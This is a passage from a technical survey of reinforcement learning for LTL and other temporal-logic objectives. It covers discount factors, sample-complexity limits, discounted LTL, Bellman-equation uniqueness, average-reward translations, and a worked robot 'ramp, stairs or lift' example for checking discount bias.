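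Lowering γ also doesn't reveal risks that are missing from the data. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a pit and the planner has tried it 100 times, there is a 0.90 probability that it has seen no failure. In that case, the estimated model gives the action zero probability of failure, whatever the discount factor. Cross-validation is unlikely to reveal the risk either, because the held-out data probably contain no failure.

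### What a longer horizon costs

When the model is known, the computation needed for planning grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. In each round, value iteration updates every state's value from the values of its successors, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to a fraction ε of its initial value takes at most about log ε / log γ rounds, the same number as the cut-off. Strategy iteration alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it. Allamigeon and colleagues report that its number of iterations grows at most in proportion to 1/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors.

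Learning from samples can take much more work. For some methods that learn without building a model, Allamigeon and colleagues give a growth rate of 1/(1−γ)³.

| γ | Value-iteration rounds for a 1% error | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 458 | 100 | 10^6 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 1,000 | 10^9 |
| 0.9999 | 46,049 | 10,000 | 10^12 |
| 0.99999 | 460,515 | 100,000 | 10^15 |

The last two columns give only growth rates. The actual amounts also depend on the size of the model and the required accuracy, and they can be far smaller for an easy problem because the rates come from worst-case guarantees. For reaching a goal, a sufficient horizon is the average task length divided by the acceptable loss of satisfaction probability. Cutting the acceptable loss to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long and multiplies the worst-case figure in the last column by 1,000, before counting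 any extra samples for the higher accuracy.

Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, whatever the discount factor. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) analyses a chain of decisions in which a single wrong choice ends the run and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. Suppose the current strategy chooses correctly with probability 0.9 at each step. To estimate how much better the correct choice is at one particular step, the learner can make that choice, complete the run many times and compare the average reward with the strategy's usual value. By the paper's formula, reducing the noise to the size of the effect takes about 190 runs when 10 decisions remain after that step, 19,000 when 50 remain and 3.8 million when 100 remain.

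A lower γ does not reduce these numbers, because all successful runs reach the reward at the same step and discounting shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor. A lower γ can reduce noise relative to the effect only when rewards arrive at different times and the learner can safely ignore the later ones.

### No fixed sample budget works for every environment

For most temporal objectives, no discount factor or learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal strategy after a number of samples fixed in advance. The standard guarantee of this kind is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability η. With probability at least 1 − η, the algorithm must return a strategy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples may depend on ε, η and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

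The two-action safety example shows why this is impossible for G safe. The learner doesn't know which action is risky or the probability δ that taking it means leaving the safe state for good.

1. In N trials, the learner sees no failure with probability at least (1 − δ)^N.
2. If it has seen no failure, the two possible environments look identical. A strategy that keeps using the risky action is certain to fail eventually, so no strategy does well in both environments. The learner can do no better than guess, and in at least one of the two environments it is wrong at least half the time.
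3. To keep the probability of error at or below η, it therefore needs ½(1 − δ)^N ≤ η, or N ≥ log(2η) / log(1 − δ).

For η = 0.05, this is 230 trials at δ = 0.01, about 2,300 at δ = 0.001 and 2.3 million at δ = 0.000001. Any fixed budget of trials is insufficient if δ is small enough.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this difficulty affects every LTL formula except those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. The exceptions include "goal within 1,000 steps" but not F goal. For every other formula, there is a pattern of labels that satisfies the formula if it repeats forever, but after any number of repetitions a different continuation can still violate the formula, or the reverse. For G F a, the pattern could be "a at every step" and the continuation "never a again". Yang and colleagues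 build environments in which a run repeats the pattern until a rare event occurs. The action chosen then determines whether the run satisfies the formula, and the learner has to observe the rare event to discover which action is right.

The theorem also covers learners that can sample any action in any state at will, so better exploration cannot avoid the problem. Translating the objective into discounted rewards cannot avoid it either, because the discount factor needed depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

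Yang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. They combined five reward translations, including the sink and the two-factor scheme, with three learning algorithms, for 15 combinations. They tested these on a small model with a rare event, whose probability p they varied from 0.1 to 0.001, and on a grid world with an adjustable probability that a move fails. For each setting, they trained the learner repeatedly, with between 10 and 100,000 samples on the small model and up to 150,000 on the grid, and measured how often its strategy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

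In the small model with the two-factor scheme and Q-learning, this success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. The other combinations and the grid world gave similar results. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as p falls. The theoretical lower bound grows only like 1/p, but even that makes it about 100 times higher at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.1. In practice a user doesn't know p, so they can't tell when they have trained long enough.

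A guarantee is possible if the user knows more about the environment. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then δ in the safety example is at least 0.01, and about 300 trials of one action are enough to tell with 95% confidence whether it is the risky one. Palasamudram and colleagues list other quantities that have made guarantees possible, such as how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, but note that these are usually unknown too. Alternatively, the algorithm can return a strategy with a guaranteed bound on how far it is from the best. The bound may be useless, but the user can tell when it is.

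For learners that can sample any state and action, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal sample bounds for a class of objectives that require something to happen again and again, subject to a constraint. It leaves open whether the result extends to all omega-regular objectives.

### What discounted LTL gains and gives up

Discounted LTL avoids the impossibility result because late events hardly change the score. In the safety example, the user wants a strategy whose score on G_λ safe is within ε of the best. Using the risky action forever loses less than ε if

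δ ≤ ε(1 − λ) / (λ(1 − ε)).

The learner therefore only has to detect risks above this level. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the level is about one in 10,000. Trying one action about 29,400 times detects any larger risk with probability 95%. If a failure occurs, the learner switches permanently to the other action. Otherwise, it keeps using the tested one. This number of trials works for every δ. It rises to about 3 million at λ = 0.9999 and grows without limit as λ tends to one.

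Alur and colleagues prove that every discounted LTL formula has a PAC learning algorithm. The algorithm truncates the problem at the cut-off for the formula's largest discount factor, then applies a known algorithm for fixed-length problems. The table gives their comparison with ordinary LTL.

| Objective | Memory for an optimal strategy | Exact solution in a known MDP | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
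| LTL | finite | possible | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, equal factors | finite | possible | possible |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | can be infinite | open | possible |

The last row is consistent because learning only requires a strategy within ε of the best.

The guarantee fixes the sample budget in advance, but the budget can still be large because the number of label histories to store grows exponentially with the cut-off. The guarantee also does not cover satisfaction probability. In the safety example, the learner may still choose the action that is certain to fail eventually. A user who chooses discounted LTL because it is learnable also accepts that it rates such a strategy as nearly perfect.

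A fixed time limit also makes objectives learnable, but Alur and colleagues point out that it reduces expressiveness. In the usual logic for finite runs, G F p and F G p both mean only that p holds at the last step, so they no longer distinguish returning to a charger repeatedly from staying there.

### Setting a discount factor to exactly one

Long horizons make planning harder, and no discount factor below one is always high enough. One response is to set γ = 1 in states where the translation does not need discounting, as eventual discounting does in every non-accepting state. The total reward remains finite, but the equations that learning algorithms use to compute it may no longer have a unique solution.

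The Bellman equations express each state's value in terms of the values of its successors. In the two-factor scheme, an accepting state has the value 1 − γ_B plus γ_B times the average value of the next state, and any other state has γ times the average value of the next state. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the start state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the system can never leave either.

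- For the accepting state, V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B·V, so V = 1.
- For the non-accepting state, V = γ·V. If γ is below one, V must be 0. If γ = 1, the equation is V = V, and any number solves it.

The true value of the non-accepting state is 0, because the system never receives any reward there. But a solver could return another value, such as 2, that satisfies all the equations and makes the wrong action look best.

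Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the values are 0 in every rejecting bottom component. A rejecting bottom component is a group of states that contains no accepting state, that a run cannot leave, and in which every state can reach every other. Model-checking software can find these components from the graph of possible transitions, but a learner in an unknown environment does not know where they are.

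Starting all values at zero solves this problem when the strategy is fixed and its transition probabilities are known, because every update in a rejecting component then leaves the value at zero. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* proves that the other values converge too, and bounds how fast they do so. Suppose n non-accepting states lie outside the rejecting components and every possible transition has a probability of at least q. Then every n + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most 1 − (1 − γ_B)q^n. With n = 5, q = 0.1 and γ_B = 0.99, the bound guarantees that the error has fallen to 1% of its initial size only after about 280 million updates. Convergence is usually faster than this worst-case bound, but setting γ = 1 does not remove the extra computation needed to look far ahead.

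Starting values also matter in learning, where algorithms often begin with high values to encourage exploration. Suppose every value starts at 1, and the action towards the accepting state succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it leads to a dead end, whose value the learner has correctly set to 0. That action is worth 0.9, but the non-accepting loop keeps its initial value of 1 forever, so the learner prefers the loop.

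Even correct values may not identify a good strategy. Suppose a robot can wait where it is or set off towards a goal that it reaches with probability 0.9. At γ = 1, setting off now and waiting one step before setting off are both worth 0.9, so the two actions tie. A strategy that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will do so at every step and never reach the goal.

With γ slightly below one, waiting is strictly worse than going, and the equations have a unique solution. But these advantages can be hard to see in practice. At γ = 0.99999, one step of waiting lowers the robot's value by only 0.000009. If a non-accepting loop starts with the value 1, its value takes about 460,000 updates to drop to 0.01, so training that stops earlier can make the same mistakes as training with γ = 1.

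## Learning without a known threshold and checking the result

In most applications the transition probabilities are unknown, so nobody can compute a discount factor that is certain to be high enough. Estimating the probabilities first does not reliably help, because a small error in one of them can change the threshold a lot.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and can take a ramp, the stairs or a lift. If it takes the ramp, it reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls into a pit. Getting to the stairs takes one step. At each step after that, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.19, falls into the pit with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays on the stairs. Getting to the lift also takes one step. At each step after that, the lift comes with probability 0.001 and takes the robot straight to the goal.

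| Action | Satisfaction probability | Average steps to the goal | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8γ |
| Stairs | 0.95 | 6 | 0.19γ²/(1 − 0.8γ) |
| Lift | 1 | 1,001 | 0.001γ²/(1 − 0.999γ) |

The ramp is optimal up to γ ≈ 0.964, the stairs from there to γ ≈ 0.99995, and the lift above that. If the lift came with a small probability q instead of 0.001, the second switch point would satisfy

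1 − γ = 0.01q / (0.19 − 0.99q).

This point approaches one as q approaches zero. But at q = 0 the lift never comes, the stairs are the most reliable choice, and the threshold drops to 0.964. A user who spends 500 steps waiting for the lift has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If that happens, the estimated model has q = 0 and its threshold is far too low. Boone and Tuynman (2025) point out in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that the Blackwell threshold is generally a discontinuous function of the model, which makes it harder to use with noisy data.

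### Letting the discount factor rise during learning

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids the need to know the threshold by solving a sequence of problems whose discount factors rise towards one. Le and colleagues first translate the objective into average reward, then prove that solving these problems in order eventually yields a strategy with the highest average reward.

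The impossibility result for discounting does not apply to average reward, because a finite delay does not change a long-run average. The rewards must still depend on earlier moves, even if the user knows all the transition probabilities. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits the petrol station once and then stays on the road has the same average reward as one that never visits it. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine, which they build in four steps.

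1. Form the product of the MDP and a deterministic automaton for the objective.
2. Find the regions in which the system can remain for ever and satisfy the objective.
3. In each region, select one action per state, so that a system that follows these actions stays there and satisfies the objective with probability 1.
4. Pay 1 for every step that the system spends among these states while following the selected actions. If it takes any other action there, pay nothing from then on.

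The charger example shows why the third step matters. The region includes the floor, so if every step in the region earned a reward, a robot that waited on the floor forever and never charged would get the highest possible average reward. With "go" as the selected action, the first "wait" ends the rewards.

The rewards also stop for the lazy robot, which waits most of the time but still satisfies the objective. A strategy's average reward can therefore be lower than its satisfaction probability, but Le and colleagues prove that it is never higher. They also show that any strategy can be changed to switch to the selected actions on reaching a region, which makes its average reward at least the original strategy's satisfaction probability. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability. A strategy whose average reward is within ε of this maximum also has a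 satisfaction probability within ε of it, which is useful because learners rarely find exact optima.

The construction requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine has to record each new transition it observes and recompute the regions. With m possible transitions, there are up to 2^m sets of observed transitions, so the general machine is exponentially large.

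At stage k of the learning algorithm, the learner solves the discounted problem with γ_k = 1 − 1/k. It must come within 1/k of the best value with probability at least 1 − 1/k². Convergence then follows from two facts.

- If one strategy's average reward is higher than another's by Δ, its discounted return is higher by about Δ/(1 − γ_k) = Δk, give or take a bounded amount. This lead eventually exceeds the tolerance 1/k. Since there are finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, some stage is late enough for all of them.
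- The expected number of failed stages is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... ≈ 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

From some stage on, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal strategies. This settled whether an algorithm can learn LTL objectives in the limit, which Alur, Bansal and colleagues had left open in 2021.

The result does not give a stopping time. In the lift example, γ_k passes the first switch point at stage 28 and the second at stage 18,902. Apart from failed stages, the user would get the stairs as the answer almost 19,000 times in a row, with no sign that it was going to change. Any sequence that rises to one works, and γ_k = 1 − 1/2^k would switch to the lift at stage 15. But the horizon then doubles at every stage, and the user still doesn't know to wait for stage 15.

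Palasamudram and colleagues object that a sequence of discount factors is unconnected to the structure of the MDP and so gives no insight into when the optimal strategy appears. Their algorithm for reaching a goal uses no discounting. At stage k it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and it simulates enough runs to find a strategy within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. The stages become reliable once the assumed minimum is no higher than the true one and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best.

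In the lift example, the smallest probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.05, so both conditions hold from stage 10 on. The probability that stage 10 or any later stage returns a worse strategy is at most 0.2%. This analysis explains the timing much better than a discount factor does, because the length of the route affects the number of simulations but not the stage. A user who doesn't know the smallest probability still can't use it to decide when to stop.

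Boone and Tuynman show that stopping can be impossible even when no mistake is permanent because the system can get from every state to every other. In their example, one strategy has an average reward of 2 and another has 2 + θ, with θ unknown. If θ is exactly 0, the learner can never rule out that it is slightly above or below 0, however much data it collects, so it can never certify either strategy as optimal. They prove that a learner can stop in finite time, with any chosen confidence, exactly when the model has a single Bellman-optimal strategy. A strategy is Bellman-optimal if changing its action in any one state cannot raise the long-run average reward or, when the average stays the same, the reward collected along the way.

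They also give an algorithm whose probability of error tends to zero when such ties exist. After t steps, it treats actions as tied if they differ by less than t^(−1/4), and then compares the tied actions on the next criterion. This threshold is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Solving the estimated model directly does not work because noise keeps breaking the tie at random.

### Average reward in a single unbroken run

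*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that cannot restart, so the learner must explore and recover from its mistakes in one long run. The paper assumes that every state of the MDP is reachable from every other and that the automaton is suitable for use with MDPs. It also requires that adding any finite beginning to a run that satisfies the objective gives another satisfying run, so no finite beginning can violate the objective. F goal, G F charger and F G yellow meet this requirement, but G safe does not.

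Under these assumptions the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because the system can always go back and try again. They rule out the choice between actions A and B from Voloshin and colleagues, since B may lead to a dead end. A reward of 1 for every accepting transition, which favours the less reliable action in that choice, is therefore safe here. The assumptions also exclude every model with a pit, including the two-route problem and the lift example, so the translation does not resolve the conflict between speed and reliability in those models.

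One obstacle is that the automaton can get stuck even though the MDP cannot. For the objective "F G a or F G not-a", the automaton has to commit to one half and cannot switch if that half turns out to be false. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state for a penalty, which has to be large enough that repeated resetting is never worthwhile. A strategy that resets once every N steps can collect almost N rewards between resets, so a penalty of about N may be necessary, and N depends on the unknown model. Average reward thus replaces the unknown discount factor with an unknown penalty. In their experiments, Kazemi and colleagues used a penalty of 1 on eight of the ten models, 2 on another and 150 on the last.

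They compared their translation with the sink and the two-factor scheme. In the first experiment, no method could restart the system. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and model, with γ between 0.99 and 0.99999, and trained each for 10 million steps. On many models, every strategy the discounted methods learned had a satisfaction probability of 0. The average-reward method found a strategy with satisfaction probability 1 on every model, but only with some settings.

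In the second experiment, the discounted methods could restart, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned all settings by hand. All three methods then learned optimal strategies, which a model checker confirmed. Each method was fastest on three of the ten models, and they tied on the other one. On a small frozen-lake grid, the average-reward method took 1.0 seconds, while the other two took 9.9 and 20.2 seconds. On a larger grid, it took 16.4 seconds, while the other two took 3.1 and 3.5 seconds.

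Kazemi and colleagues conclude that average reward is more effective than discounting for continuing tasks. But the second experiment suggests that the discounted methods failed in the first mainly because they could not escape parts of the product MDP, not because γ was too low. Testing the discounted methods with the reset action would show how much discounting itself contributes.

The 2026 journal version by Kazemi and colleagues also allows states that the system eventually leaves for good, provided that finite beginnings have no effect on the objective, as with G F a. It adds a second goal, which is to maximize the average of another reward while still satisfying the objective. A strategy that achieves this maximum may need unlimited memory. Suppose a robot has to return to its charger again and again but earns 1 per step only while it is away. If it stays away for k rewarded steps between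 visits and needs two unrewarded steps for each visit, it averages k/(k + 2), so it can approach an average of 1 only by making ever longer trips. By calling the robot back with a small, fixed probability at each step, the learner can find a finite-memory strategy that comes as close to the best average as the user wants. In seven case studies, the learned strategies satisfied the objective with probability 1 and came within about 0.1 of the best average.

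### Discounting correct answers in language models

When a task always ends and a program can check the result, the user can choose the discount factor by measuring undiscounted success. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for language models that solve mathematics problems, using the discount on reasoning tokens described earlier.

The paper's main theorem shows that the order of priorities already derived for reaching a goal also holds within any restricted class of strategies. This matters because a given language model can represent only some strategies. Blackwell-optimal strategies in the class have the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate, the shortest correct solutions on average. A threshold below one exists if the class is finite, as is the class of strategies that always choose the most probable next token.

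The researchers did not try to compute the threshold. They suggest a bisection search for the lowest γ at which training accuracy still matches that of undiscounted training. For the reported results, they chose the discount factor that gave the shortest answers among those that met this condition. The table compares accuracy and average length in tokens for six of the twelve model-test pairs.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Length without | Length with |
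|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became shorter in all twelve pairs, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of them, by at most 1.2 percentage points. In a separate sweep of discount factors on GSM8K with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower values reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

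These results support using the method to save tokens without much loss, but they do not establish that the chosen γ lies above the threshold. Each question has its own threshold, and gains on some questions can offset losses on hard ones, leaving the average unchanged. The ten-point gain on AMC 2023 also suggests that the undiscounted baseline is not necessarily the best achievable, although that test has only 40 problems. Finally, a bisection search assumes that accuracy changes direction at most once as γ rises, but the double reversals described earlier show that this is not always true.

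### A check that needs no threshold

A user with a learned strategy can look for damage from discounting in five steps.

1. Hold the strategy fixed and determine its satisfaction probability without discounting, with a model checker if there is a model and by simulation otherwise.
2. If there is a model, compute the highest satisfaction probability that any strategy can achieve.
3. Solve the problem again at several larger discount factors, for example with a horizon ten times as long each time.
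4. At each discount factor, record the strategy, its discounted value and its undiscounted satisfaction probability.
5. Repeat the training at one of the discount factors with fresh data and a new random seed.

Suppose that training at γ = 0.99 in the lift example produced a strategy that takes the stairs. For a fixed strategy, a model checker solves one equation per state. On the stairs, the success probability x satisfies x = 0.19 + 0.8x, so x = 0.95. For the second step, the same calculation gives 0.8 for the ramp and 1 for the lift, so the best achievable value is 1. The user now knows that the learned strategy falls short by 0.05, without having tried another discount factor.

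The second step can give a wrong estimate if the software stops too early. Value iteration starts the lift's success probability at 0 and raises it by at most 0.001 per round. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would stop after two rounds, with an estimate of 0.002 for a strategy that always succeeds. Bounded value iteration, which Palasamudram and colleagues use, avoids this by also computing an upper bound and stopping only when the two bounds are close. The method has to merge groups of states in which the system can circulate for ever, because otherwise the bounds may never meet.

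Simulation has a similar weakness. Running the stairs 10,000 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.002. But if each run stops after 1,000 steps, 37% of the lift runs are still waiting. Counting those as failures would put the lift's success probability at 0.63 and make the stairs look better, which is the same bias as in the discounted problem. It is safer to report the range from 0.63, if all unfinished runs fail, to 1, if they all succeed. With a limit of 10,000 steps, fewer than one run in 10,000 remains unfinished.

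No finite run can settle an objective such as G F a, so the user has to check that the run has entered a bottom component under the strategy (a group of states the run can never leave) and that this component contains an accepting state. This check requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

The table shows the results of the third and fourth steps, along with exact solutions and two extra discount factors at the ends of the range.

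| γ | Optimal action | Discounted value | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ramp | 0.720 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | stairs | 0.895 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | stairs | 0.944 | 0.95 |
| 0.9999 | stairs | 0.949 | 0.95 |
| 0.99999 | lift | 0.990 | 1 |

A user who had no model and stopped at a discount factor of 0.9999 would have seen the same strategy while the horizon grew a hundredfold. The discounted value also seems to settle just below 0.95, but this shows only that the value of the stairs approaches their own satisfaction probability, not that the stairs are optimal.

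A user who cares only about reliability can ignore a change of strategy that leaves the satisfaction probability the same. If the translation has a separate parameter for accepting visits, the sweep has to raise both that parameter and γ, keeping γ much closer to one than the other parameter.

### Discount bias or estimation error

A low satisfaction probability can come from the discount factor, errors in the data or training that has not converged. To tell these causes apart, the user can compare the learned strategy with an alternative on both the discounted value at the training γ and the undiscounted satisfaction probability. If the objective is to reach a goal, the same simulated runs can be used to estimate both measures. The fraction of runs that reach the goal estimates the satisfaction probability. The average of γ^k over all runs estimates the discounted value for any γ, where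 k is the step at which a run reaches the goal and failed runs count as 0.

At γ = 0.9999, the stairs have a higher discounted value than the lift (0.949 versus 0.909) but a lower satisfaction probability (0.95 versus 1). The learner has therefore solved the discounted problem correctly by choosing the stairs, and more data would only reinforce that choice. The remedy for this discount bias is a higher γ or a different translation.

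If the learned strategy is worse on both measures, the discount factor is not the cause. At γ = 0.99999 the lift is better on both, so if the learner still returns the stairs, the error is elsewhere. To find it, the user can solve the learner's estimated model exactly. If the exact solution is the lift, the training had not converged; if it is the stairs, the estimates are wrong. This test is not possible for a learner that builds no model, but results that vary between random seeds, or change with longer training at the same γ, point to one of these two errors.

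Estimation error can also make a sweep look better than it should. If the data contain no arrival of the lift, the stairs are optimal in the estimated model at every γ above 0.964. Even an undiscounted solver then computes a best achievable probability of 0.95, so the learned strategy appears optimal. It takes about 3,000 steps of waiting to see the lift at least once with probability 95%. The data may also miss the falls into the pit, which would make the stairs look certain to succeed. The first step of the check therefore needs runs the learner did not use. In 1,000 fresh runs on the stairs, about 50 would end in the pit.

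This is why the third step varies γ on fixed data and the fifth varies the data at fixed γ. If the shortfall shrinks as γ rises, it comes from discounting. If it shrinks with more data, it comes from estimation or unfinished training. A shortfall can have both causes, and an estimated model with a false threshold may hide the discount bias until the data improve.

### What an unchanged strategy rules out

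Even with exact solutions in the true model, a sweep over discount factors can miss switch points. The next one may lie above the largest discount factor tested, as in the example, and two may lie between neighbouring values. Solving directly for the highest satisfaction probability avoids both problems but requires a reliable model.

The sweep does exclude strategies that are both fast and more reliable. Let V be the best discounted value at the largest γ. A strategy that reaches the goal with probability p, after m steps on average when it succeeds, is worth at least p(1 − (1 − γ)m). It cannot be worth more than V, so

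p ≤ V / (1 − (1 − γ)m)

as long as (1 − γ)m is below one. At γ = 0.9999, V is 0.9494. A strategy that takes 100 steps on average can therefore succeed with probability at most 0.959. From about 506 steps on, the bound reaches 1 and excludes nothing, which leaves room for the lift with its 1,001 steps. If V is only an estimate, the user has to add its margin of error before applying the formula.

Knowledge about the task can close the remaining gap. If the robot's battery lasts only 100 steps, every successful run is shorter than that, and the sweep proves that the stairs are within one percentage point of the best strategy. The stairs could be up to five points worse than the best strategy, given the same sweep, if the robot can wait at the lift indefinitely.
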